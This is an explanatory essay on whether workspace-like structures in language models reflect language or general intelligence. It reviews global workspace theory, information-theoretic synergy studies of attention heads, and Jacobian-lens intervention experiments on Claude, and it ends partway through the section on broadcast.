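# Do global-workspace-like structures in language models come from language or from general intelligence?

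## The question and what would answer it

A global workspace is a small shared channel through which many otherwise separate processes exchange information. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that the human brain has one, and that a person is conscious of something when it occupies that channel. His proposal is now one of the leading scientific theories of consciousness. In 2026 two research groups reported that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, develop during training an internal organisation that resembles a global workspace, although no engineer designed it.

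Two groups that studied language models drew conclusions that extend well beyond them. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, found that components in the middle layers of several models together carry information that none carries alone. They took this as a sign that such processing is "a fundamental property of intelligence". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a small set of word-like internal states that Claude can report and reason with. They suggested that learning systems converge on this arrangement under the right computational pressures. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global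 Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) agreed that the workspace may be a "universal computational solution" for flexible processing.

Every model in either study learned mostly from text and answers in text, and the adult humans they are compared with also use language. People and language models therefore share at least two unusual traits. They can apply what they know to a wide range of tasks, and they use language. Either trait could explain the likeness, and a more careful comparison of the same pair would not help, because both would still have both traits. The overlap in language also goes further, since people wrote the text the models learned from, and researchers usually look for a workspace, in people and in Claude, by asking what the system can put into words.

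Progress therefore depends on studying systems that have one trait without the other, such as one that writes fluently but reasons badly, or a capable one that uses no words. The answer also matters for tools like the one Gurnee and colleagues built, which translates a model's internal states into lists of words. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, warns in his contribution to the commentary that such tools may fail on future models that reason in vectors instead of text.

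### Global workspace theory

Baars wanted to explain why the stream of consciousness is serial and very narrow when the brain does an enormous amount at once, nearly all of it unconsciously. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (Baars, Geld and Kozma, 2021) traces his answer to early artificial intelligence. Groups led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had built problem-solvers out of many specialised programs that cooperated through a fleeting shared memory. In the brain, the specialists are circuits that recognise faces, parse sentences or keep the body upright, all working in parallel and without awareness. Contents compete for the shared space, and the few that enter it at any moment are broadcast to specialists throughout the brain.

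Baars and colleagues compare broadcast, which sends a message to every specialist, to a fire alarm. Nobody can know in advance which responders a fire will need, so the alarm reaches all of them and each interprets it locally. Specialists could instead send messages directly to one another, which *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) describes as a pairwise architecture. If each of *n* specialists needs its own one-way link to every other, the system needs *n*(*n* − 1) links. With a common format, each specialist needs only one link in and one link out, or 2*n* in total. For 20 specialists, that is 380 links against 40. However, the common format creates a bottleneck, since the channel holds little and contents must compete for it.

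Dehaene's favourite illustration is a low-fuel warning light, which he used again in his 2026 lectures at the Collège de France, *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*. In the car, the information that fuel is low stays in one circuit and turns on one lamp. A driver who notices the lamp can slow down, remember a petrol station, change the route or mention it to a passenger. The information is the same in both cases, but many more processes can use it in the driver than in the car.

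Dehaene, Naccache and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this psychological idea into a claim about neurons. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) describes their version, in which neurons with long-range connections link the specialists in both directions. These neurons are densest towards the front of the brain. A content enters the workspace by ignition, when the workspace neurons that code for it switch on suddenly and together while inhibition silences the others. According to *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, for a visual stimulus to enter, neurons in the visual cortex must first represent it explicitly. Their activity must be strong and long enough to reach a second network in the parietal and prefrontal cortex. Signals from below and attention from above must then push the whole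 assembly into a state that sustains itself. In recordings, activity on trials where people see a stimulus diverges from activity on trials where they don't around 200 to 300 milliseconds after it appears.

All this depends on knowing when somebody is conscious of something, and the usual test is to ask them. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, treat people's reports as primary data and look for the brain states that accompany them. This method has revealed a surprising amount of processing that people cannot report. In one experiment, participants judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Another number, flashed beforehand and masked so that nobody saw it, still sped up the answer, and sped it up more the closer it was to the visible one. Participants had perceived the hidden number, processed its meaning and even begun to prepare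 a hand movement without being aware of it. Keeping information in mind over a delay, combining operations in a new way and acting on one's own initiative do seem to need conscious access. A shared channel ought to help with these flexible uses of information.

Relying on participants' reports also brings language into the experiments, though participants can press a button instead of speaking, and some researchers now design experiments with no report at all. Even in people, it takes effort to separate a workspace from reporting on its contents. Mashour and colleagues describe a late brain wave that they had earlier proposed as the most consistent sign of ignition in scalp recordings. It disappears when a stimulus is irrelevant to the participant's task, even though the participant later reports having seen it. Researchers still dispute whether the wave marks access itself or the processing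 that follows.

Access to information also differs, at least as a concept, from felt experience. The philosopher Ned Block used "access consciousness" for the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action, and "phenomenal consciousness" for what it is like to be in a state. Dehaene and Naccache think that a full account of access will leave nothing else to explain, but Block and others disagree. The 2026 findings concern only access. A workspace-like structure is a part or format inside a network that shows some of the properties above, and finding one does not settle whether the network has felt experience.

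### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, networks that handle text as a row of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. For every token position the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. At the start it encodes little more than which token stands there. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector, computes something and adds the result:

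new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

Each layer has many attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Some models split this block into "experts" and run only a few of them for each token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

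Training has two main stages. In pretraining, engineers adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across a huge amount of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example answers and rewards. To find out what a part of the finished network does, researchers can remove or silence it and see what goes wrong, a procedure called ablation.

Every layer of a transformer reads from and writes to the residual stream, which makes it a shared channel but does not alone make it a workspace. The stream carries everything the network computes for later layers, including parts of speech and the number of characters in a line, so the question is whether some small part of this information has a special status. Information passes through the layers once, in order, and returns to the first layer only when the model writes a token and reads it back. The brain's workspace sustains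 itself through recurrent connections, which a transformer can at best imitate by having many layers.

### Four explanations

If a language model has a workspace-like structure, it might have one because it learned from language. Words are discrete and speakers recombine them endlessly, so a network that absorbs enough text could acquire units it can reuse in many contexts, whether or not it reasons well. Dehaene and Naccache report a hint of this in their commentary. Activity along Claude's reportable directions is "spiky", with far more extreme values than a bell curve would give, as expected if a continuous system is emulating discrete symbols. But they link symbols in people to mathematics and music as much as to speech. Dehaene also holds that the basic mechanism of access is similar in humans and other animals, and that symbols make its contents richer. If he is right, the existence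 of a workspace depends little on language, although language affects what it can hold.

Another possibility is that the structure takes the form of the system's output. Gurnee and colleagues observe that a language model can act only by emitting tokens. Every internal result must eventually become words, so it is convenient to store results in a format close to words. Nanda adds a mechanism by which training could produce this. Many circuits have to use the same direction in the residual stream to represent, say, basketball, but any direction would do. Training on different texts pushes towards many arbitrary directions, which tend to cancel out, while the direction that leads to the output word "basketball" recurs and builds up. On this account, a model that also produces images could develop a visual part to its workspace. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest a variant in which the inputs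 matter too. Because the model both receives and produces text, words are the simplest shared format. This variant falls between the output-format explanation and the language one, and distinguishing them would require a system with different inputs and outputs.

The general-intelligence explanation offers a reason for a shared format to exist, which the previous two ideas largely don't. General intelligence here means the ability to use the same knowledge for many tasks, including new ones. To work out (3 + 4) × 2 in a single pass, a network needs to represent seven somewhere, though seven is in neither the question nor the answer. A private code between two circuits is enough if only one later circuit ever reads that seven, but a common code is far more efficient if any of a hundred circuits might need it. In Nanda's example, models retrieve facts about Michael Jordan, including basketball,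 as soon as they process his name, before the text indicates which fact will matter. Because the pressure toward a shared format comes from flexible reuse rather than skill, a network that plays a single game at a superhuman level need not develop one.

Finally, the network's design and training might be enough to produce a workspace-like structure, whatever the data. A transformer's layers all communicate through one stream, and next-token training rewards keeping information there that will be useful later. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found no synergistic core in untrained networks, which rules out the architecture alone as the cause. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) calls the core a general property of trained transformers. However, the evidence it cites comes from transformers trained on text, so it cannot show what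 the same design would do with other data.

These explanations are partly compatible. The need to reuse results could explain why a shared channel exists, the output format could explain why its contents resemble words, and the architecture could explain why it appears at a certain depth. Language could also matter because it promotes general intelligence. Text contains arithmetic, gossip, law and chess, so a network that must predict all of it faces an unusually wide range of tasks. If language matters because of this variety, equally varied training without words should work just as well. Language and general intelligence are competing answers only if language contributes something that no other rich source of tasks could.

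Taken singly and in their simplest form, the four explanations lead to different expectations:

| System | Language | Output format | General intelligence | Architecture and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that writes fluently but reasons poorly | Clearly present | Any structure is in words | Weak or absent | Present if design and training match those of large models |
| Language model that also generates images | Present, mainly in words | Words plus a visual part | Present, in no particular format | Present wherever layers share a stream |
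| Vision model trained without text | Absent | Any structure follows its outputs, such as categories or patches of image | Present only if the model serves many tasks | Present if design and training are similar |
| Game-playing network | Absent | Any structure is in moves | Weak for a single game, stronger across many | Present if design and training are similar |
| Animal | Absent or rudimentary | Any structure is in actions | Present in species that solve new problems flexibly | Depends on the brain's wiring |

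No single row is enough to answer the question. Small models differ from large ones in capacity and amount of training as well as in reasoning, so a weak structure in a small model might only reflect its limited capacity. Studying animals removes language as a factor, but their brains have recurrent loops and long-range connections, and a monkey's workspace could depend more on those than on its intelligence. A vision model may also be a transformer, in which case finding a workspace-like structure in it would be strong evidence against the language explanation but almost no evidence against architecture as the cause. The same result in a network of quite different design would be evidence against both.

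### What counts as evidence

In their part of the commentary on Claude, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and two co-authors distinguish three increasingly strong claims about how closely a model resembles a global workspace. The first is that the model has a privileged set of representations available for report and flexible use. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared machinery that controls what enters and what effects it has. The third adds the rest of the classical theory: specialised modules, a bottleneck, broadcast to all the modules, and selection that depends on what the workspace already contains. They find strong support for the privileged set in Claude and some signs of a unified stream, though not enough to convince them. They also note that nobody has shown that Claude has the clearly separate modules the classical theory assumes.

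A structure's position in the middle layers is weak evidence for any of these. Middle layers are far from both the input and the output, so information there would probably be more abstract and more thoroughly mixed even without a shared channel. Showing that a middle layer contains some fact is not much stronger evidence, since a network can encode information it never uses.

Stronger evidence comes from intervention. If a content is broadcast, replacing it with another should change the answers to many unrelated questions, each in the appropriate way. If the structure is selective, the same replacement should not affect routine processing. Ablating the structure should hurt tasks that need flexible reasoning more than removing an equal amount of other material would. Capacity has to be measured separately, by counting how many contents are active at once. A structure that passes all of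 these tests is a good candidate for a workspace even without ignition, which in brains depends on loops that transformers lack. Ignition would still strengthen the case, and Dehaene and Naccache propose testing for it by showing a model an image at gradually rising contrast and checking whether the candidate structure switches on abruptly while earlier layers respond in proportion.

The choice of method can also bias the result. As Butlin and his co-authors caution, a method that searches for internal directions with large effects on the output will find influential ones, so their influence is poor evidence of a single shared mechanism. The Jacobian lens, the tool behind the findings in Claude, needs a vocabulary of output tokens. It would have to be adapted for a monkey or a vision network that emits no words, and failing to find a workspace with a clumsy adaptation would be weak evidence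 that none exists. The synergy measure that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used needs only a record of how a system's parts vary over time, which is why researchers could use it on human brains before anyone tried it on language models. But it measures how parts combine information, which does not by itself show that one content is available to all of them.

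## Information integration in the middle layers of language models

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues based their comparison of language models and brains on one quantity, synergy. The term has a narrow technical meaning, and readers who don't know it can easily read too much into the findings.

### Redundancy and synergy

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between two variables, written I(*X*; *Y*), is the average number of bits by which learning *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The information that two sources, *X*₁ and *X*₂, give together about a target *Y* can differ from the sum of what each gives alone. The sum counts information twice if both sources provide it, and leaves out information that the sources provide only in combination.

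Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, splits the total into four parts. Redundant information is available from either source. Each source may also have unique information that the other lacks, and synergistic information appears only to someone who has both. The parts must satisfy three equations:

I(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

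I(*X*₁; *Y*) = redundant + unique₁

I(*X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique₂

Two fair coin tosses give pure synergy when the target is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Seeing one coin leaves the target equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each source alone gives 0 bits. Since no part can be negative, the last two equations imply that the redundant and unique parts are zero. Both coins together determine the target, so they give 1 bit, all of it synergy. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses a version in which one source holds a message bit scrambled with a random bit and the other holds the random bit, so recovering the message requires both.

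In a case of pure redundancy, both sources and the target are copies of the same coin toss. Each source alone gives 1 bit of information about the target, and the two together also give 1 bit. The only solution to the equations without negative parts is then 1 bit of redundancy, with no unique information or synergy.

Losing one of the copies removes no information about the target, whereas losing one coin of the exclusive-or pair removes all of it. Riedl and Rosas describe this as a general trade-off, in which redundancy makes a system robust and synergy lets the same number of components carry more information.

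Most real cases fall in between, and there the equations are not enough, because they contain four unknowns. Researchers have to add a rule for calculating one of the parts. A common choice, the minimum-mutual-information rule, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two amounts that the sources give alone:

redundant = min{I(*X*₁; *Y*), I(*X*₂; *Y*)}

Substituting this into the equations makes synergy equal to whatever the pair gives beyond the better of its two members.

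### From coins to attention heads

Brain recordings have no separate target variable, only activity that changes over time. An extension called integrated information decomposition therefore uses the pair's own future as the target. It starts from the information that two components at one moment give about the same two components at the next:

I(*X*¹ₜ, *X*²ₜ; *X*¹ₜ₊₁, *X*²ₜ₊₁)

Information in two components can be redundant, unique to the first, unique to the second, or synergistic. It can be in any of these four categories at one time step and any of them at the next, which gives 16 combinations. For example, unique information becomes redundant when one component copies it to the other. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of the combinations, synergistic information that stays synergistic and redundant information that stays redundant.

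A transformer has no built-in unit of time, so they counted each generated token as one time step. They had each model write 100 tokens in response to each of sixty prompts, ten from each of six categories. The categories ranged from correcting grammar and labelling parts of speech, through arithmetic and common sense, to imaginative writing and social situations. At every token, they recorded the length of the vector each attention head produced. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they recorded the outputs of its experts instead.

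This gives every head a time series, much like the activity trace of a brain region. They ran the decomposition on every pair of heads (44,850 pairs in a model with 300 heads) and ranked each head by how far synergy outweighed redundancy in its pairs with other heads. Because the ranking is relative, some heads would rank highest in any network, so the informative result is where in the network those heads are.

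The synergistic heads sat in the middle layers of Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek, while heads near the input and output were mostly redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the human brain has a similar layout, with redundancy in the sensory and motor areas and synergy in the association areas between them. *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) reports that human brains rely more on synergy than the brains of other primates do.

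Interactions between heads also form the same two kinds of network found in brains. If each head is a point and the strength of each pairwise interaction is a link, the synergy links form an efficient network, in which short routes connect most points, while the redundancy links form separate clusters.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tracked the core through the training of Pythia-1B, a small open model with published snapshots from throughout the process. Untrained networks lack the core, and it emerged as the model trained.

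### Damaging and training the core

None of this shows that the core does anything useful, so the group removed heads and measured the effect. They fed the damaged model the text that the intact model had written, which kept early mistakes from piling up, and compared the two models' predictions for each next token. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]

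where *p* is the intact model's probability for token *x*, *q* is the damaged model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D is zero when the two agree and rises when the damaged model neglects tokens that the intact one favours. Removing the most synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than removing heads in random order. Damage to the core, whether by ablation or by added noise, also took a disproportionate toll on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

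In another experiment, they updated only part of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, choosing either its synergistic core, its redundant components or a random subset. Under reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and receives rewards for good answers, training the core worked best, with an effect size (Hedges' *g*) of about 1.4 against the random subset and about 5.0 against the redundant components. Under supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example solutions, the choice made no significant difference. They connect this to earlier evidence that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation while supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation.

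Hedges' *g* measures a difference in standard deviations, here across five training runs per condition, so a large value can reflect a small absolute gain. If the standard deviation across runs is half a percentage point, a *g* of 5 is a gain of about 2.5 points. The smaller effect size is more relevant because it compares the core with a random subset of components instead of the least promising ones. However, this comparison doesn't control for depth. A random subset includes heads from the first and last layers, so the advantage could come from training middle layers rather than from training synergistic heads. Comparing more and less synergistic heads within the same layers would test whether synergy matters independently of depth.

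Researchers disagree about how much the middle layers matter. Several groups have found that they can skip or remove some of these layers with little loss in performance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those groups used tasks that need little integration. This would explain why the same layers matter for mathematics.

### A replication with a less tidy middle

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences later repeated much of the analysis in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They applied the same kind of decomposition to five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models as they solved ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. In each model, synergy was strongest inside the network and weaker towards the first and last layers, though the peak was often off-centre. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, synergy peaked between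 the early and middle layers. In Llama 3.1, synergistic and redundant heads alternated, and in Gemma 3 the pattern was broad and noisy.

The profile also depended on the components measured. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had left out ordinary feed-forward blocks. When Zhang and colleagues measured those blocks alone in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, synergy rose gradually towards the later intermediate layers, and a pronounced central region appeared only when they added attention. The ablation result held up better, with accuracy falling fastest when they removed synergistic heads first and slowest when they removed redundant heads first.

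Two further experiments bear more directly on whether the middle layers hold information that can be reused. In one, the models read short patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. The researchers trained a simple classifier on one vocabulary to identify the rule from what a single layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other vocabulary. The classifier transferred best in the interior layers, where the visible word became harder to identify. The models had separated the pattern from the particular words, as flexible reuse would require, although the patterns still consisted of words.

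In the other experiment, they subtracted one layer's contribution from the input to a later layer and recalculated the later layer's output. Removing contributions from the middle layers changed the output most. This is relevant evidence because in a workspace, many parts of the model use the same content. But the test removes everything a layer contributed at once, so it cannot show that many parts use the same piece of it.

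### How far to trust the measure

The agreement between the two groups shows that the pattern recurs in similar models. It does little to validate the measure, because Zhang and colleagues used essentially the same one, including the size of each head's output as a proxy for its content. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so a head that switched from one to the other would appear unchanged. A head could likewise write about basketball at one token and tennis at the next without changing the recorded value. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this proxy is a simplification.

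A more serious problem is that the minimum-mutual-information rule can give positive redundancy for unrelated sources, as Riedl and Rosas themselves warn. Suppose the target consists of two independent fair coin flips, and each source shows one of them. Intuitively, each source gives 1 bit of unique information, and there is no synergy because neither flip helps predict the other. But the rule sets redundancy to the smaller amount of information that either source gives alone, which here is 1 bit. This leaves no unique information, so synergy must be 1 bit for the total to be 2.

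The version for time series has the same fault. If two switches are set at random, independently of each other, and then never move, each switch's position perfectly predicts its own next position and carries no information about the other's. Zhang and colleagues' formula assigns this pair 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, while several of the other fourteen parts are positive or negative and cancel out. So heads that do steady, separate jobs could score as highly synergistic without combining any information.

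The core might instead be where heads differ most from one another, with little duplication between them. The ablation results would look much the same, because removing a head does damage when no other head has its information, just as removing half of a synergistic pair does.

Other rules avoid this fault. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses one that keeps each source's relation to the target fixed and varies how the sources relate to each other. Synergy is the information that the sources together give about the target in the real system, beyond the minimum they give under any of these variations. By this rule, synergy is zero for the two independent coins and still 1 bit for the exclusive-or.

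Different rules can give different answers even in simple cases where some synergy is plausible. Suppose the target is 1 if two fair coins both land heads and 0 otherwise. The coins together give 0.81 bits about the target, which the minimum-mutual-information rule divides into 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas calculate 0.31 bits of synergy with a third method, which measures how much one could reveal about the target while keeping each coin secret. They describe the minimum-mutual-information rule as standard for variables that follow a bell curve but say it may be unsuitable elsewhere. They attribute the rule to the synergistic core study, but that study's methods section gives Williams and Beer's original formula, which takes the smaller amount separately for each value of the target and then averages. The two formulas agree on all the coin examples here,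 including the faulty one.

Rosas is an author of both papers, so his and Riedl's defence of the core is not independent. They argue more broadly that AI researchers use "emergence" too loosely, and propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. They regard the core as a strong example because it appears in both heads and experts, removing it hurts performance, and training it helps. But the core study measures synergy about the pair's own next state, not about whether the model answered correctly, so the evidence linking the core to performance has to come from the ablation and training experiments.

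Riedl and Rosas recommend that researchers try a second time lag and a second redundancy rule, and compare the results with surrogate data that preserve irrelevant regularities, such as each component's tendency to resemble its own recent past. The switches show why the comparison with surrogate data matters. In *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues followed this practice with brain recordings made under psychedelics, repeating the analysis with two other decompositions. The core study varies the type of component but describes only one lag and one redundancy rule.

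Finally, every score is calculated from pairs of heads, so the method would miss information that three heads encode jointly but no two of them contain. Riedl and Rosas explain that the number of parts in a full decomposition grows so fast that it becomes intractable at around six sources, so some shortcut is necessary with hundreds of heads. The core is therefore, at best, a region with many synergistic pairs, and its larger-scale organisation remains unmeasured.

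### A property of intelligence, or of trained language models?

Even if the measure does pick out genuine integration, it is a further step to claim that synergy is fundamental to intelligence. The replication does not help with that step, because it too covers only transformers trained mainly on text. The prompts are also linguistic, including the arithmetic ones, which are word problems about apples and trains. The evidence fits the language explanation, the general-intelligence explanation and a version of the architecture-and-training explanation in which transformers need training before the structure appears. It is almost no help in assessing the output-format explanation, because the lengths of vectors don't show whether their contents resemble words.

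Pythia-1B develops a synergistic core, although it produces passable text and reasons poorly. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest claim, that synergy belongs specifically to general intelligence, because such a model should then have little synergy. The core might still grow with ability, but testing that would require comparing the amount of synergy across models of different strength, and relative rankings within each model don't allow that comparison.

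The order in which Pythia-1B acquires its abilities could help show whether the synergistic core comes from language or general intelligence. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues used 34 training checkpoints and eight model sizes to study when models' representations begin to resemble activity in the human language network. The resemblance tracked the models' grasp of linguistic rules more closely than their ability to use language for reasoning and other purposes. The same design would show whether the synergistic core appears with grammar or with reasoning. The study did not measure synergy, so its results do not answer this question.

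An even simpler test would compare tasks. If the core serves flexible reasoning, word problems should engage it more than labelling nouns and verbs does. The core study's six prompt categories seem well suited to this, but its appendix lists the prompts without separate results for grammar and reasoning. Riedl and Rosas suggest a similar experiment that varies how much a story requires the model to track different characters' beliefs. They predict that synergy will rise in the core and stay level elsewhere.

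Riedl and Rosas also expect models that write out their reasoning to carry less synergy in each pass through the network, because these models can put intermediate results into the text and read them back. A more capable model could then have a weaker core, which complicates any simple link between synergy and intelligence. They also predict an abrupt shift from redundancy to synergy in "grokking", when a small network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule. Grokking experiments often use modular arithmetic, which involves no language, so a clear shift there would count against the language explanation. But a network that can only do modular arithmetic is hardly intelligent in the general sense, so the shift would not clearly support the intelligence explanation either.

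How much a model resembles the brain also depends on what is compared. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares attention heads with human neural recordings and then removes the best matches, which does far less damage than removing the heads with the greatest causal importance for the task. Heads can therefore resemble the brain in one respect without being the most important for the task, and the overlap between brain-likeness and importance in the core study may be specific to synergy.

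Some who find the convergence persuasive also support a wider theory. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) argue that the features consciousness theorists look for overlap with those that general intelligence requires, though they call this the most speculative part of their work. Rosas and Murray Shanahan co-wrote both this paper and the core study, so the paper adds an argument for convergence more than an independent group of supporters.

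Researchers cannot apply the existing procedure unchanged to a capable system without language. An image classifier, for example, generates no tokens and processes a picture in a single pass, so there is no series of steps to record. Researchers could show it video and count each frame as a step, but the results would then partly reflect how quickly the scenes change. They could treat successive layers as time steps, but then they could no longer compare early, middle and late layers in the same way. Or they could drop time altogether, collect responses to thousands of separate images, and measure what pairs of components reveal about a target such as the object in the picture. Each choice changes what synergy means, so a fair comparison would have to run a language model through the same new procedure.

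Work on other kinds of network uses "synergy" in incompatible ways. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examines a model of biological cells by silencing features in groups of three. The combined effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects in only 7 of 5,000 cases and fell short of it in 4,703, which the paper describes as an absence of synergy. But the two coins in the exclusive-or example would also fail this test, because removing either one destroys the whole bit, and removing both therefore does less damage than the sum of the two separate losses. So the result is not evidence that a transformer without language lacks synergy in the sense that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use.

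Even finding a synergistic core in a vision model would not be enough to show that the model has a global workspace. A workspace broadcasts content to many processes, and when each process has a copy, the information is redundant. In the sixteen-part scheme, broadcasting would appear as unique or synergistic information becoming redundant. The core study instead ranks heads by information that stays synergistic. It may have found a place where models combine information, but tracing a particular thought to the many processes that use it requires a method that can distinguish one thought from another.

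## The set of reportable concepts inside Claude

Gurnee and colleagues on the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops Claude, built a method for finding states inside Claude that dispose it to say a particular word if the occasion arises. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from reportability, as psychologists do with people, and then tests whether those states do anything besides support speech. Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some repeated on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

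### The Jacobian lens

For a given prompt, let *h* be the residual stream at one layer and one position. A small change to one number in *h* passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and at later ones. For small changes the effect is proportional, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix can record it. Each entry gives the change in one number of a final vector per unit change in one number of *h*. Multiplying the Jacobian by *W*, the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores, gives the effect of changing each number in *h* on the score of every token.

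A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes Claude's general disposition to say a word with effects specific to that prompt. Suppose that strengthening the "spider" direction always raises the score of "spider" by 0.2, and that in one context out of a hundred, a question about how many legs a spider has, it also raises the score of "8" by 2. From that question alone, the direction would appear to mean "8". Averaged over all hundred contexts, however, the effect on "8" is only 0.02, while the effect on "spider" is still 0.2.

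Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged over a thousand passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. Within each passage they averaged over every position *t* and every position *t*′ at or after it:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, *t*)

This gives one matrix per layer. To read a vector *h* from layer *l*, they use *J*ₗ as a stand-in for all the layers above it:

token scores = *W* · norm(*J*ₗ *h*)

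Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. The highest-scoring tokens form the readout. Each row of the product *W J*ₗ is the lens vector for one token, the direction that on average makes Claude more likely to say that token now or later.

An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out *J*ₗ and applies *W* directly, as if every layer used the same code as the final one. It works well near the output but produces gibberish in earlier layers. The tuned lens uses a formula fitted to predict the final output from each layer, and it tends to give the answer early. On a prompt that leads to the colour of Mars, it gave "red" from layer 38 onward, with layer numbers scaled so that the last is 100. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Nanda explains that a fitted predictor picks up whatever the model is going to work out from its present state. An infinitesimal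 change can't trigger that further computation, so the Jacobian picks up only what is already there.

### The J-space

Claude's vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so one can build practically any activation from enough lens vectors in the right amounts. An activation is distinctive only if it can be built from a few of them. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that one can build from positive amounts of at most *k* lens vectors, where *k* is usually no more than 25.

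For example, if three lens vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, positive mixtures of two at a time reach every point of the plane. If *k* is 1, however, the J-space is just three rays from the centre, and nearly every point lies off them. Any activation then has a J-space part, which is the nearest point on a ray, and a remainder. In Claude, the J-space part accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity at every layer, which leaves a large remainder to compare it with.

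### Swapping one concept for another

When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" stood out in the readout just before the answer. They replaced its lens vector with the one for "Rugby", and Claude answered "Rugby". To test whether the J-space affects such answers more than the rest of Claude's activity does, they also built concept representations without the lens. They recorded Claude's activity as it was about to talk about each concept and subtracted the average for other concepts. They then split each representation into its J-space part, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder, and adjusted the two to equal strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among Claude's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%, and in none when they kept the J-space from changing in response.

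A lens that selects directions for their effect on words should find directions that affect reports. The same directions can also affect silent reasoning, which is less expected. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8", and "spider" appears in the readout partway through, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to "6".

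The team repeated this on 90 two-step questions, again with representations built without the lens. Swapping the J-space part produced the answer that fits the new concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which holds well over 80% of the variance, did so in 28%. When they held the J-space fixed during the remainder swap, the rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect came from changing the J-space later in the computation.

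Swapping the intermediate concept takes effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If the vector for "France" already contained much of "Paris", swapping France for another country would change the capital without a second step of reasoning, and both swaps should start to work at the same depth. Nanda, who considered this possibility in detail, thinks the result makes it unlikely.

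An arithmetic problem provides even stronger evidence. As Claude works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its readout shows 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 21 with 63 makes 133 (63 × 2 + 7) the favoured answer, and replacing 42 with 63 makes it 70 (63 + 7). In both cases, Claude applies the remaining steps to the inserted number. But swapping the 4 or the 17 has essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, with only its result entering it.

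To test for broadcast, Gurnee and colleagues made the same France-to-China swap in several questions, and Claude gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, points out that the swap would have changed at most one answer if Claude had a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

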